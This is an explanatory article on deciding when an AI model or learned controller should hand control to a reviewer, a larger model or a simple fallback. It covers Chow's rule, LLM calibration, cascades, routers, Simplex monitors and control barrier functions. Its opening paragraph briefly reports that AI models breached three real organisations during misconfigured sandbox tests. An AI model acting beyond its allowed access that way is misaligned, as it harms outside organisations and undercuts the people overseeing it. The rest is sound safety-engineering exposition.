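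Engineers also have to set up a sandbox correctly. If someone leaves a network connection open by mistake, the agent's code runs normally and nothing reveals the error. Engineers can look for such gaps by trying forbidden connections from inside the sandbox before starting the agent. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

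## Deciding when one part should hand over to another

A rule that sends refunds above €100 to a manager specifies only when the model hands over a case. A complete handoff specification has five more parts: who or what checks whether the rule applies, what information is passed along with the case, how long the receiver has to act, when control returns, and what happens if the receiver cannot act. The table specifies a handoff for uncertain refunds and shows how a designer might leave out each part.

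| Part | Complete version | Incomplete version |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Confidence in the decision is below 96% | The prompt tells the model to "escalate difficult cases" |
| Evaluator | Code compares a tested confidence score with the limit | The model decides whether its own answer is good enough |
| State passed on | The order, the messages, all tool results and any action already taken | The reviewer sees only the last message, and repeats a refund that the model has already issued |
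| Time allowed | Four working hours | The case waits in a queue over a long weekend |
| Return | The program carries out the reviewer's decision, and the model then writes to the customer | The reviewer and the model both write to the customer |
| Receiver cannot act | The case goes to a second reviewer, and no money moves until someone decides | The program treats silence as approval |

These gaps are easy to miss in a demonstration, where the reviewer is at the desk and answers at once. Formal descriptions can have them too. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) defines cascades in which a cheap model passes a question to a more expensive one when the cheap model's confidence score is too low, and the last model always returns its answer. This simplification is reasonable for measuring accuracy, but a real program also needs a plan for when the last model is unsure or offline.

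If a driver has ten seconds to take over a car travelling at 20 metres per second, the car covers 200 metres in that time. The system must either detect the problem that far ahead or have something else control the car until the driver is ready.

### Chow's rule and calibration

Suppose a wrong refund costs an American shop $200, and having a person review the decision costs $8. Let p be the probability that the model's decision is right. Acting on it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × $200. Deferring costs $8, if the reviewer is always right. Deferring is therefore cheaper when:

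(1 − p) × 200 > 8, or p < 0.96

If an error costs L and a review costs c, the program should defer when p, the probability that the model's answer is right, is below 1 − c/L. This is Chow's rule, named after the researcher who studied the trade-off in 1970. If a review costs $8, the threshold is 99.6 per cent for a $2,000 error and 20 per cent for a $10 error. With only two possible answers, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 50 per cent, so a $10 error never justifies a review. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of the rule in which the cost of deferring varies from case to case.

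The rule works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence, p, matches how often it is right. Suppose the model reports 97 per cent confidence on a group of cases but is right on only 90 per cent of them. Since 97 is above the threshold of 96, the program acts, at an average cost of 0.10 × $200 = $20 a case. A review would have cost $8, so poor calibration has led the program to choose the more expensive option.

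The shop can correct this by recording how often the model is right at each stated confidence and using that rate instead. A reported 97 then becomes 90, and the program defers. But the shop needs to find out whether the model was right in the cases where the program acted, and a customer who received an undeserved refund may never report it.

Chow's rule can give the optimal decision without exact probabilities because, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains, the decision depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls. In the refund example, reporting 97 per cent when the truth is 99.5 doesn't change the decision. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) therefore overstates the requirement when it objects that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice.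 Errors that move an estimate across the threshold do change the decision, and *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which Chow's rule performed poorly when the estimates were significantly wrong.

### How well language models report confidence

Some language models give useful confidence figures, while others give figures that are worse than having none. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and asked for each answer with a probability from 0 to 100 that it was correct. It rated the models by Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability as a fraction and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Someone who guesses at random among four options and reports 25 per cent each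 time scores 0.1875 on average.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five models scored worse than honest guessing. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367. Nearly all the probabilities it stated were either near 25 or between 80 and 100 per cent.

The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so it does not isolate calibration. The researchers also measured average confidence minus average accuracy, and found that calibration errors differed by model and subject. Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four question categories, which in the refund program would mean paying for unnecessary reviews. Flash-Lite was severely overconfident about spatial puzzles and exact wording in books, but slightly underconfident about facts it had no way to know. A single correction for all subjects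 would not work for Flash-Lite, and a shop would have to measure calibration on its own refund cases.

Stating the threshold in the prompt does not ensure that the model applies it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using a prompt that told them to answer only if their probability of being correct was above a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75 per cent, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20 to 91 per cent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 per cent should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points. The models responded to the option to abstain, much as they might to "unclear" in a schema, rather than to the threshold.

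Moon also gave the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly.

Larger models respond more to thresholds, but not accurately. Moon cites a study in which four frontier models abstained more often as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 75 and 90 per cent, they still scored worse than if they had abstained on every question. In another study that Moon cites, GPT-4o was told to answer whenever its confidence exceeded 10 per cent, but it abstained on 47 per cent of questions. GPT-4o does seem to use some form of confidence, though its cut-off differs from the one the developer wrote. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that a calibrated measure of its confidence predicted abstention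 about ten times as strongly as question difficulty or the other factors tested.

It is therefore better to extract a confidence score from the model and have code compare it with the threshold. Moon did this by asking each model, in a fresh chat, whether its answer was correct, and recalibrating the probability it gave to "correct". Because code made the comparison, raising the threshold could never increase the number of answers. The quality of the decisions still depended on the recalibration data. The method clearly beat the "I abstain" prompt at a threshold of 50 per cent when it was recalibrated on the test questions themselves, but it did worse than the prompt at 75 per cent when it was recalibrated on a different set of trivia questions.

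### Training a model to defer to a particular expert

The refund calculation assumed a perfect reviewer. If the reviewer is wrong with probability q, deferring costs 8 + 200q dollars, and the threshold falls to 0.96 − q. If the reviewer is wrong 3 per cent of the time, the program should defer below 93 per cent.

In practice, q varies from case to case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that detects melanoma but is unreliable on tumours without pigment. Chow's rule with a fixed cost would send those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even less reliable on them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. Rejection learning penalises the model by a fixed amount for each case it passes on. The paper's alternative, learning to defer, penalises it by the loss that the other decision-maker would incur on that case. The two methods are equivalent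 when that loss is the same for every case.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the best rule when all errors cost the same and asking the expert is free. The system should defer when:

the model's highest probability for any answer ≤ the probability that the expert is right on this case

To learn this rule, they add one output to the model, meaning "defer". Each training example contains the case, the correct answer and the expert's answer. Training rewards the model for putting probability on the correct answer, and also on "defer" when the expert was right. Suppose the correct decision on a refund is "approve" with probability 0.7 and "deny" with probability 0.3, and the reviewer is right on such cases with probability 0.9. The ideal outputs are these three probabilities divided by their sum, 1.9, which gives 0.37 for "approve",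 0.16 for "deny" and 0.47 for "defer". The system chooses the largest output, so it defers to the reviewer.

An engineer could instead train the model first, estimate the expert's accuracy separately and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag show why this can fail when the model has limited capacity. In their example, the data fall into two groups, and the model can separate answers only with a straight line. Training it alone produces a line that fits neither group. But the expert handles the larger group perfectly, so the model should learn only the smaller one and leave the rest to the expert. It can learn to do this only if training takes the expert into account.

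Learned deferral needs a record of the expert's decisions on the training cases. The resulting rule is fitted to that expert, so it would be out of date if a new review team had different weaknesses. Madras and colleagues tested their method on partly synthetic data because real decision data were hard to obtain. They found that deferral improved accuracy or fairness even when decision-makers were biased or inconsistent, but simulated decision-makers don't get tired or start to trust the model too much, as real ones can.

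### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer and a confidence figure with a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. For a 90 per cent rate, it works as follows:

1. Collect 99 past cases with known correct answers that the model did not train on.
2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer. A high score means the model did badly.
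3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the limit.
4. For a new case, include every answer whose score would be at or below the limit.

Suppose the limit is 0.65, so the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.35. If the model gives "approve" 0.8 and "deny" 0.2, the set contains only "approve", and the program acts. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, both answers are in the set, and the program defers.

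The set is guaranteed to contain the correct answer with a probability of at least 90 per cent, even if the model is not calibrated. When the new case's score is ranked with the 99 old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it has at least a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90. This reasoning depends on the cases being exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 99 old cases and the new one is equally likely. That assumption fails if the returns policy changes or if fraudsters learn which requests the program approves.

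The guarantee also applies only to all cases taken together, so the error rate can be higher among those on which the program acts. Suppose half of all refunds produce a set with both answers, which cannot miss the correct one. If the sets miss the correct answer for 10 per cent of all refunds, those misses all fall in the other half, where the program would act on a wrong answer 20 per cent of the time.

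*Conformal Cascade* (2026) uses these sets to decide when a small language model should pass a question to a larger one. The cascade accepts an answer when it is the only one in the set and passes the question on when the set contains several. The paper combines the guarantees for each stage into one for the whole cascade. Users of such a system should check whether a quoted error limit covers all questions or only those that a particular model answered.

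### Cascades of language models

A cascade saves money when the cheap model handles most questions alone. Bouchard tested cascades built from eight models on five benchmarks, with nine ways of scoring confidence. Two-model cascades beat the best single model available for the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points on average. Allowing more than two models improved average accuracy in only 17 of 135 comparisons, by at most 0.43 points.

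Escalation helps only if the first model is wrong and the next one is right. A score that identifies generally difficult questions will send many cases to a stronger model that also fails on them. Bouchard measures this with AUROC, the probability that a correct answer receives a higher confidence score than a wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that the score is no better than chance. Let a₁ and a₂ be the two models' accuracies. A₁ and A₂ measure how well the first model's score separates right from wrong answers by the first and second model. Compared with escalating the same number of questions at random, the average gain in accuracy over all escalation rates is:

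a₁(1 − a₁)(A₁ − 0.5) − a₂(1 − a₂)(A₂ − 0.5)

Suppose the first model is right 70 per cent of the time and the second 85 per cent, and that A₁ is 0.8. If the score is unrelated to the second model's errors, A₂ is 0.5 and the gain is 6.3 points. If the two models tend to get the same questions wrong and A₂ is 0.75, the gain falls to 3.1 points, although the score predicts the first model's errors as well as before.

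How closely the first model's deferrals match its errors can matter more than its accuracy. In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), a Llama model with 405 billion parameters did worse alone than one with 70 billion, yet worked markedly better as the first stage of a cascade. The paper identifies this match as a strong indicator of how well a cascade will work.

Some models' stated confidence is of no use in deciding when to hand over to a larger model. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) simulated cascades on 2,100 scoring decisions in educational assessment, using three pairs of small and large models. The small Gemini model's stated confidences were so close together that no threshold from 0.01 to 0.99 brought the cascade near the large model's accuracy.

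### Why triggers are hard to specify

A router chooses a model before any model has answered, so it must predict from the question alone which one will be right. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks in *The Routing Plateau*. Even the best setups scored 10.6 to 29.4 percentage points below an oracle that always picks a model with a correct answer if there is one. The top five methods differed by an average of only 0.22 points, and one of them only looks up which models did well on similar past questions. Ten times more training data, larger text encoders and further training raised accuracy by 1.24 points on average.

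Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with a different set of models in *LLMRouterBench*. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) restates their averages for 20 small models. The best single model scored 68.0 per cent, the best router 71.9 and the oracle 91.6. Choosing the best model for each dataset, without looking at individual questions, would have scored 73.1. So the routers mostly learned to tell types of question apart, such as mathematics from code, and rarely learned which model would fail on a particular problem.

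The oracle has an unfair advantage because, with many models, one of them may guess correctly by luck. Lu and colleagues tested for this on their own benchmark by sampling each answer ten times and using the majority result. About 93 per cent of the gap remained, so such luck explains little of it.

Routing can still be worthwhile. When choosing among larger models, the best routers in Li and colleagues' tests were up to 4 per cent more accurate than GPT-5 alone, or matched it at up to 31.7 per cent lower cost. Several routers did not beat GPT-5. The commercial service OpenRouter scored 24.7 per cent lower, although it chose from a different set of models.

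A trigger is hard to design because it has to recognise the inputs on which the model is wrong. For a decision with two possible answers, a perfect trigger would solve the whole task, because code could reverse every wrong "approve" or "deny" it identified. The shop would then need neither the reviewer nor a better model.

Practical triggers avoid this by detecting something easier to detect than error. The €100 limit is based on how much money a mistake could lose, regardless of whether the model is right. A test suite can reject a faulty program without being able to write a correct one. In Cofer's taxiing demonstration, the monitors measured how far the aircraft had strayed from the centreline, so they did not need to detect that afternoon light would confuse the network. That works only if the error shows while there is still time to correct it, as with a slow aircraft but not with a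 refund that has already been paid.

Lu and colleagues suggest giving a router part of a model's answer before it chooses which model to use. Cascades already use the first model's complete answer, but they have to generate all of it even when they discard it.

### Failures of the switch itself

A good trigger can still cause trouble if the system acts on every change in its value. Suppose a network steers a car, and a conventional controller takes over when the car is more than 0.50 metres from the centre of its lane. If successive readings are 0.49, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.51, control changes hands at every reading. Engineers prevent this with two thresholds, a method called hysteresis:

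```
if active == "network" and distance > 0.50:
    active = "fallback"
elif active == "fallback" and distance < 0.30:
    active = "network"
```

Between 0.30 and 0.50 metres, whichever controller is active stays active. The gap has to be larger than the sensor noise, but a wide gap keeps the less capable controller in charge for longer. The gap also doesn't stop a slower cycle in which the fallback centres the car, the network regains control and the car drifts out again. Limiting how many times control can be handed back would stop that cycle. A similar limit would also help when a reviewer keeps sending a refund back to a model that keeps deferring it.

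Stale state can also cause errors at a handoff. Suppose a program records an order at noon, a colleague refunds the customer by phone at one, and a reviewer approves the same refund at three using the noon record. To avoid paying twice, the program should check the order again just before it pays. Controllers can also hold stale state internally. Many conventional controllers add up past errors and use the total in their next command. If such a controller keeps adding while the network is steering, its first command after the handoff may be a large, sudden correction for errors it couldn't have fixed.

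The output can also jump when both controllers are working properly. If the network is steering 4 degrees left and the fallback calculates 3 degrees right, an immediate switch turns the wheels by 7 degrees in one step. Limiting the change to 2 degrees per second makes the transition smooth, but it then takes 3.5 seconds. A car at 20 metres per second travels 70 metres in that time, so an emergency may justify the jump.

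Switching rules can leave some inputs assigned to neither part. If the code uses the network below 0.50 metres and the fallback above it, a reading of exactly 0.50 selects neither. A faulty sensor may produce the special value "not a number", which makes both comparisons false in most programming languages. The steering might then hold its last position. Every switch therefore needs a default part to handle inputs that match no rule.

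*When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (2021) was an early comparison of ways to combine two controllers. Its benchmark paired conventional controllers with ones trained by reinforcement learning, in which good outcomes earn rewards, except that the water tank used two learned controllers. The paper tested switching according to the state of the system, averaging the two outputs, and choosing one at random every 0.1 seconds or every second. Four search tools then made 30 attempts each to find inputs that broke a safety requirement in simulation. The table shows the total number of successful attempts out of 120, so lower is better.

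| System | Switching by state | Averaging | Random, every 0.1 s | Random, every 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 13 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Engine fuel control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 59 |
| Water tank | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chemical reactor | 25 | 1 | 0 | 90 |

The paper recommends switching by state because it did best in most cases across all the measures, including average error. On these safety searches, however, it never beat averaging. When each controller ran alone in the chemical reactor, the tools made the conventional one fail in 118 attempts and the learned one in none, so switching brought back part of the conventional controller's weakness. The switching rule was a hand-chosen threshold, without the safety proofs that some switching rules have.

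Switching rapidly between controllers may still be harmful, even though choosing one at random every 0.1 seconds gave good results. That interval was the simulation's smallest time step, and switching so quickly probably blended the two outputs, much as averaging does. When a randomly chosen controller ran for a full second, a bad choice had time to do damage. The simulation also had no valves or steering gear that rapid switching could wear out.

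## Fallback controllers and safety filters

For a machine that moves, engineers can decide when to hand control from a neural network to a simple, trusted controller by checking whether that controller could still keep the machine safe if it took over now. As long as it could, the network can stay in control, even if it is driving badly. This test is easier to write than rules that depend on detecting the network's mistakes, which is hard to do.

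### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture has three parts. The primary controller does the job well, but nobody has verified it. It can be a neural network, a complicated program or a human pilot. The fallback controller is simple enough to analyse and may only brake. The switching monitor selects which controller acts at each step. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* that researchers first proposed the design for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems, and later used it to update control software while a system was running.

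The monitor needs to know from which states the fallback can still succeed. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time. The monitor therefore works with a recoverable set, R, which has to meet two conditions:

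1. No state in R breaks a safety rule.
2. If the system is in R and the fallback acts, the next state is also in R.

Let x be the current state, u the command that the primary controller proposes, and F(x, u) the state that this command would lead to one step later. The switching rule is:

- If F(x, u) is in R, apply u.
- Otherwise, apply the fallback's command.

Suppose the system starts in R. If the monitor accepts u, the next state is in R, because the monitor has checked that. If the monitor rejects u, the fallback acts, and the next state is in R by the second condition. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the system never leaves R or breaks a safety rule.

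This argument holds however the primary controller chose u, even if the command came from a badly trained network or from an attacker who has taken over the computer. Engineers can also replace or retrain the primary controller without repeating the proof, which is useful for a component that changes often. Hobbs and colleagues see this as a near-term route to certifying autonomous controllers, and the standards body ASTM has published a Simplex-based standard for unmanned aircraft.

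The guarantee holds only if the monitor has the correct current state, its model F predicts the next state correctly, and someone has shown, usually with an offline proof, that R meets the second condition. For simple machines, a formula can describe R. For more complicated ones, the monitor can simulate the fallback from the proposed next state and check that the machine safely reaches a small set of states that engineers already trust, such as a car standing still. Longer simulations allow a larger R, but noise and model errors affect them more.

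### A braking example

A network drives a car at 20 m/s towards a parked lorry. The monitor checks the gap every 0.1 seconds. Between checks, the network could accelerate at up to 3 m/s². The fallback brakes at 8 m/s². If v is the speed, T the time between checks, a the worst-case acceleration and b the braking rate, the car needs this much room to wait for the next check and then stop:

distance = vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)² / (2b)

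- Until the next check, the car covers 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1² = 2.0 m.
- Its speed is then 20 + 3 × 0.1 = 20.3 m/s.
- Braking from that speed takes 20.3² / 16 = 25.8 m.
- The total is about 27.8 m.

The network may keep control while the gap is at least 27.8 m. Below that, the monitor must switch to the fallback controller at once, although the car could stop from its current speed in 25 m. The extra 2.8 m allows for full acceleration by the network before the monitor can act again. A monitor that also reads the proposed command can be less strict, because it doesn't have to allow for full acceleration when the network is already braking.

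If the distance sensor can be wrong by 2 m, the true gap may be 2 m shorter than the reading, so the monitor must switch when the reading falls below 29.8 m. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the car needs another 4 m.

Errors in the model can matter much more. On a wet road where the car brakes at only 4 m/s², the required gap is 53.5 m, before allowing for the sensor or the delay. A monitor that still assumed 8 m/s² would leave the network in control at a gap of 30 m, even though the car needs 50 m to stop.

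### Returning control to the network

In the traditional design, the fallback stays in control once it has taken over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds a rule for returning control to the network and a way to correct the network while the fallback is in control.

The return rule has two proposed versions. In the first, the monitor simulates the network for a number of steps and returns control to it only if the monitor would not have to switch back to the fallback controller in that time. In the second, which is simpler, the monitor waits until the system is well away from the switching boundary, as in hysteresis. The choice affects how often control switches but not safety, because the original switching rule still applies after the network regains control.

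While the fallback is in control, the network runs in shadow mode. It receives the real state and outputs a command. Software simulates the result for one step without applying the command. The network receives a reward based on performance if the command is recoverable, and a large penalty if it is not. Phan and colleagues chose not to train the network on the fallback's commands, because it might then learn to imitate the fallback and perform worse.

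The researchers tested a related choice on a simulated inverted pendulum, a pole that a controller must keep upright. They ran two training algorithms for a million steps each. In one version, the software replaced each unrecoverable command with a safe one and trained the network on the replacement. In the other, it trained the network on its original command with a penalty. They then tested every network from 1,000 random starting positions. Networks trained on replacements produced an unrecoverable command in every run, while networks trained with penalties never did. Training on a filter's replacements can thus keep a network from learning to avoid its own mistakes. The pendulum is a small problem with a fully known state, so the difference may be smaller on other problems.

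Switching back from the fallback too soon can also make a system unstable, even if each controller is stable on its own. A standard remedy is a dwell time, a minimum period that the fallback must stay in control. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) works out a dwell time for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its planned path on a pavement.

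The team's fallback controller steers towards a point 1 m ahead on the path and drives at no more than 0.5 m/s. The team simulated it 1,190,700 times, with different starting positions on random paths. Within the recoverable set derived from these runs, the slowest recovery took 12.45 seconds, which the team used as the dwell time. The robot strayed at most 0.681 m from the path. It can move 0.05 m in one control period, so the team set the switching limit 0.05 m lower, at 0.631 m.

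They then tested the whole system in a more detailed simulator, with 480 runs across all controllers and two tracks. To provoke failures, they also used a learned controller whose training they had stopped early. The table gives the results on the track with square corners.

| Controller | Largest distance from path | Average distance from path | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, training stopped early | 2.753 m | 1.092 m | 0.805 m/s |
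| Learned, fully trained | 1.375 m | 0.305 m | 0.730 m/s |
| Fallback alone | 0.539 m | 0.164 m | 0.490 m/s |
| Simplex, training stopped early | 0.936 m | 0.198 m | 0.500 m/s |
| Simplex, fully trained | 0.708 m | 0.182 m | 0.492 m/s |

Simplex kept both learned controllers within the 1 m limit. But on this track, the fallback alone was practically as fast and stayed closer to the path. On a gently curved track, adding the fully trained controller raised the average speed slightly, from 0.498 m/s with the fallback alone to 0.543 m/s. Jäger and colleagues blame the lost speed on a cautious estimate of the recoverable set and on the long dwell time.

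Both Simplex versions also strayed further than the 0.681 m that the analysis had predicted. The researchers explain that the sharp corners created situations that their simulations had not covered. Although there were over a million simulations, they did not prove that the robot would stay within the predicted distance. It stayed within 1 m because the design had a safety margin.

### Checking the fallback's plan at run time

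For many machines, nobody can prove that a fallback always works. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace that proof with a check of each plan before the system relies on it. Their version works as follows:

1. The primary controller proposes one command.
2. The fallback, which may itself be an unverified neural network, adds further commands that should bring the system to a state where it can remain safe.
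3. The monitor simulates the whole plan. If every state is safe and the system can repeat the last command forever without danger, the monitor stores this plan in place of the old one.
4. The system carries out the next command in the stored plan.

If the new plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the system continues with its current plan, which is still safe because it passed an earlier check. This guarantee holds even if both controllers are faulty, provided that the system starts with a safe plan, the monitor is correct and the model is accurate.

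A monitor that rejected every new plan would be safe, but it would never let the primary controller act. The paper therefore also proves a transparency theorem: the primary controller stays in control throughout if its commands are always recoverable, the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan.

The main case study simulates groups of F-16 fighters that start evenly spaced around a circle. The primary controller sends each aircraft straight across, so they would all meet in the middle. The fallback uses neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers have mostly analysed ACAS Xu with two aircraft at a time. The first stored plan has every aircraft fly in clockwise circles. The monitor requires the aircraft to stay at least 1,500 feet apart.

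| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks without the monitor | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the networks alone turned the aircraft much further off course than necessary. With 15, the aircraft flew in a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

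These results show that two unreliable controllers can form a safe system if the model is right. They don't show what happens when it is wrong, because the monitor predicted the flights with the same kind of simulation that produced them. Speed could also be a problem. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, so a single processor simulating all 15 in turn could look only about seven seconds ahead in the two seconds between decisions.

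In a second study, Mehmood and colleagues did allow for uncertain sensors or small disturbances. Their monitor took about 2 milliseconds to calculate every position that seven simulated robots might reach. The robots' motion follows much simpler equations than an aircraft's, which makes such calculations easier.

### Filters that change a single action

A safety filter changes the primary controller's commands only when they would be unsafe. One kind, the shield, blocks or replaces an action that would take the system out of its safe region. For example, suppose a warehouse robot uses one unit of charge for each square it crosses, and it has seven units left when it is six squares from its charger. A step away would leave it seven squares from the charger with six units, so the shield blocks that step and allows a step towards the charger. Researchers have used shields to enforce rules about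 the order of events while a network learns by trial and error.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends combining shields with switching. A shield can correct an isolated bad action, but the fallback controller should take over completely if the assumptions behind the learned controller no longer hold, for example because its perception has become too uncertain.

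For commands that vary continuously, such as braking force, engineers can use a control barrier function. This is a function h of the system's state that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. For the braking car, h can be the distance left over after an emergency stop:

h = gap − v² / (2b)

The filter allows h to shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero:

rate of change of h ≥ −k × h

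The constant k sets how late and how sharply the filter intervenes. At each step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the acceleration u that minimises (u − u₀)², where u₀ is the acceleration output by the network, subject to the condition on h and the car's physical limits. If u₀ already meets these constraints, the filter leaves it unchanged.

For the car, the condition works out as u ≤ b × (k × h / v − 1). With v = 20 m/s, b = 8 m/s² and k = 1 per second, it gives these limits:

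| Gap | Distance left over, h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 35 m | 3 m/s² (the car's own limit) |
| 45 m | 20 m | 0 |
| 35 m | 10 m | −4 m/s² |
| 25 m | 0 | −8 m/s² (full braking) |

The Simplex monitor would do nothing until 27.8 m and then brake as hard as possible. The filter intervenes much earlier and more gently. Passengers would probably prefer this, and it causes less wear than repeated switching, but it restricts the network somewhat well before any emergency. Hobbs and colleagues also found that filters acted more gradually and were slightly more conservative in a simulation of a vehicle approaching an obstacle.

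The difficult part is finding a suitable h. There must always be an available command that satisfies the condition, or the optimisation has no solution. The braking car meets this requirement because full braking keeps h from shrinking. When there are several conditions, such as avoiding a lorry ahead and a cyclist alongside, each may have a solution on its own even though no single command satisfies them all. Hobbs and colleagues therefore advise keeping a fallback controller for cases when the filter finds no solution. The equation also describes continuous control, so a computer that acts every 0.1 seconds needs an extra margin.

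### Auto GCAS

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, has flown on F-16 fighters since autumn 2014. The pilot is the primary controller, and the fallback is one fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft until the wings are level and then pulls up at 5 g. The system continually predicts the path this manoeuvre would take and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the path would come within a buffer distance of the terrain, the system flies the manoeuvre. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the ground.

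In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness during a turn at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted to him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft level and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The publicly available cockpit video is strong evidence that the mechanism can work in a real emergency, but one rescue is not enough to estimate how often it would fail.

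The designers ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. One pilot had said that a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Engineers concluded from the results that an intervention would not be a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment to pull up.

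Other requirements cover situations where the manoeuvre itself would be dangerous. Auto GCAS must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. For example, a faulty navigation unit could make Auto GCAS roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Pilots can interrupt a manoeuvre, turn the system off or choose smaller buffers for low flying.

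### Neural networks on a pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues built Simplex systems around neural networks on real hardware, using two isolated virtual machines on one chip. The network ran on ordinary Linux in one virtual machine, while the other contained the monitor, the fallback controller and the connections to the motors, so a crash or break-in on the network's side could not reach the motors directly.

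Their first machine balanced a real pendulum. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor calculated an instability index, which was 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable set. The fallback took over when the index reached 1 and returned control once it fell below 0.1. The monitor also checked that the network's outputs arrived on time. The slowest measured response took 3.976 of the 4 milliseconds available. In the run shown in the paper, a strong push sent the network towards instability, and the fallback restored balance.

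The Simplex proof requires the monitor to predict the next state, but this monitor checked only the current one. It could therefore switch only after the pendulum had left the estimated set, and one bad command could in principle carry the pendulum beyond recovery before the switch. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this. They left the prediction out because computing time was limited and their estimate of the set was cautious, and the problem never occurred in their tests. The result is good evidence that the system works for that pendulum, but the full Simplex guarantee does not apply.

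Their second machine was a rover in a corridor about 2 m wide. The monitor used distances from a lidar, which measures range with laser pulses. As the rover came closer to a wall, the fallback limited its speed to 1.5 m/s and then to 1 m/s, and finally stopped it until a person released it. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond sensor cycle. In another run, the researchers simulated an attack by doubling the network's speed commands. The fallback slowed the rover near the walls, and the rover finished the course.

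The team made the side zones smaller than the front ones because larger zones would have caused many needless stops in such a narrow corridor. Isolating the two computers protects against software faults and attacks, but the network and the monitor used the same lidar distances, so if the lidar missed an obstacle, both would receive wrong data.

### Driving stacks at Nvidia, Mobileye and Waymo

Car makers and their suppliers disagree about how much conventional code to keep alongside a learned driving model. Musk says Tesla removed nearly all of it. Nvidia runs two complete sets of driving software, or stacks, side by side, as its chief executive, Jensen Huang, explained at the CES trade show in January 2026. One is Alpamayo, a model trained end to end, from camera images to driving, and the other is a classical stack whose decisions engineers can trace. A "policy and safety evaluator," as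 Huang called it, gives Alpamayo control when its confidence is high that the model can handle the situation safely, and otherwise gives control to the classical stack.

On that account, Nvidia's choice looks more like deferral by confidence than like the Simplex rule. Confidence that a network will drive well doesn't show that the other stack could still keep the car safe if the network drove badly. The evaluator may also check for this, but Huang did not mention such a check in his talk or give any switching thresholds or rates.

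Mobileye has published a rule precise enough for outsiders to examine. Its Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which dates from 2017, defines safe distances and the response a car must make when it no longer has them. For a car following another, the required gap is the braking distance calculated earlier, minus the distance the car ahead needs to stop:

gap = vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)² / (2b) − w² / (2c)

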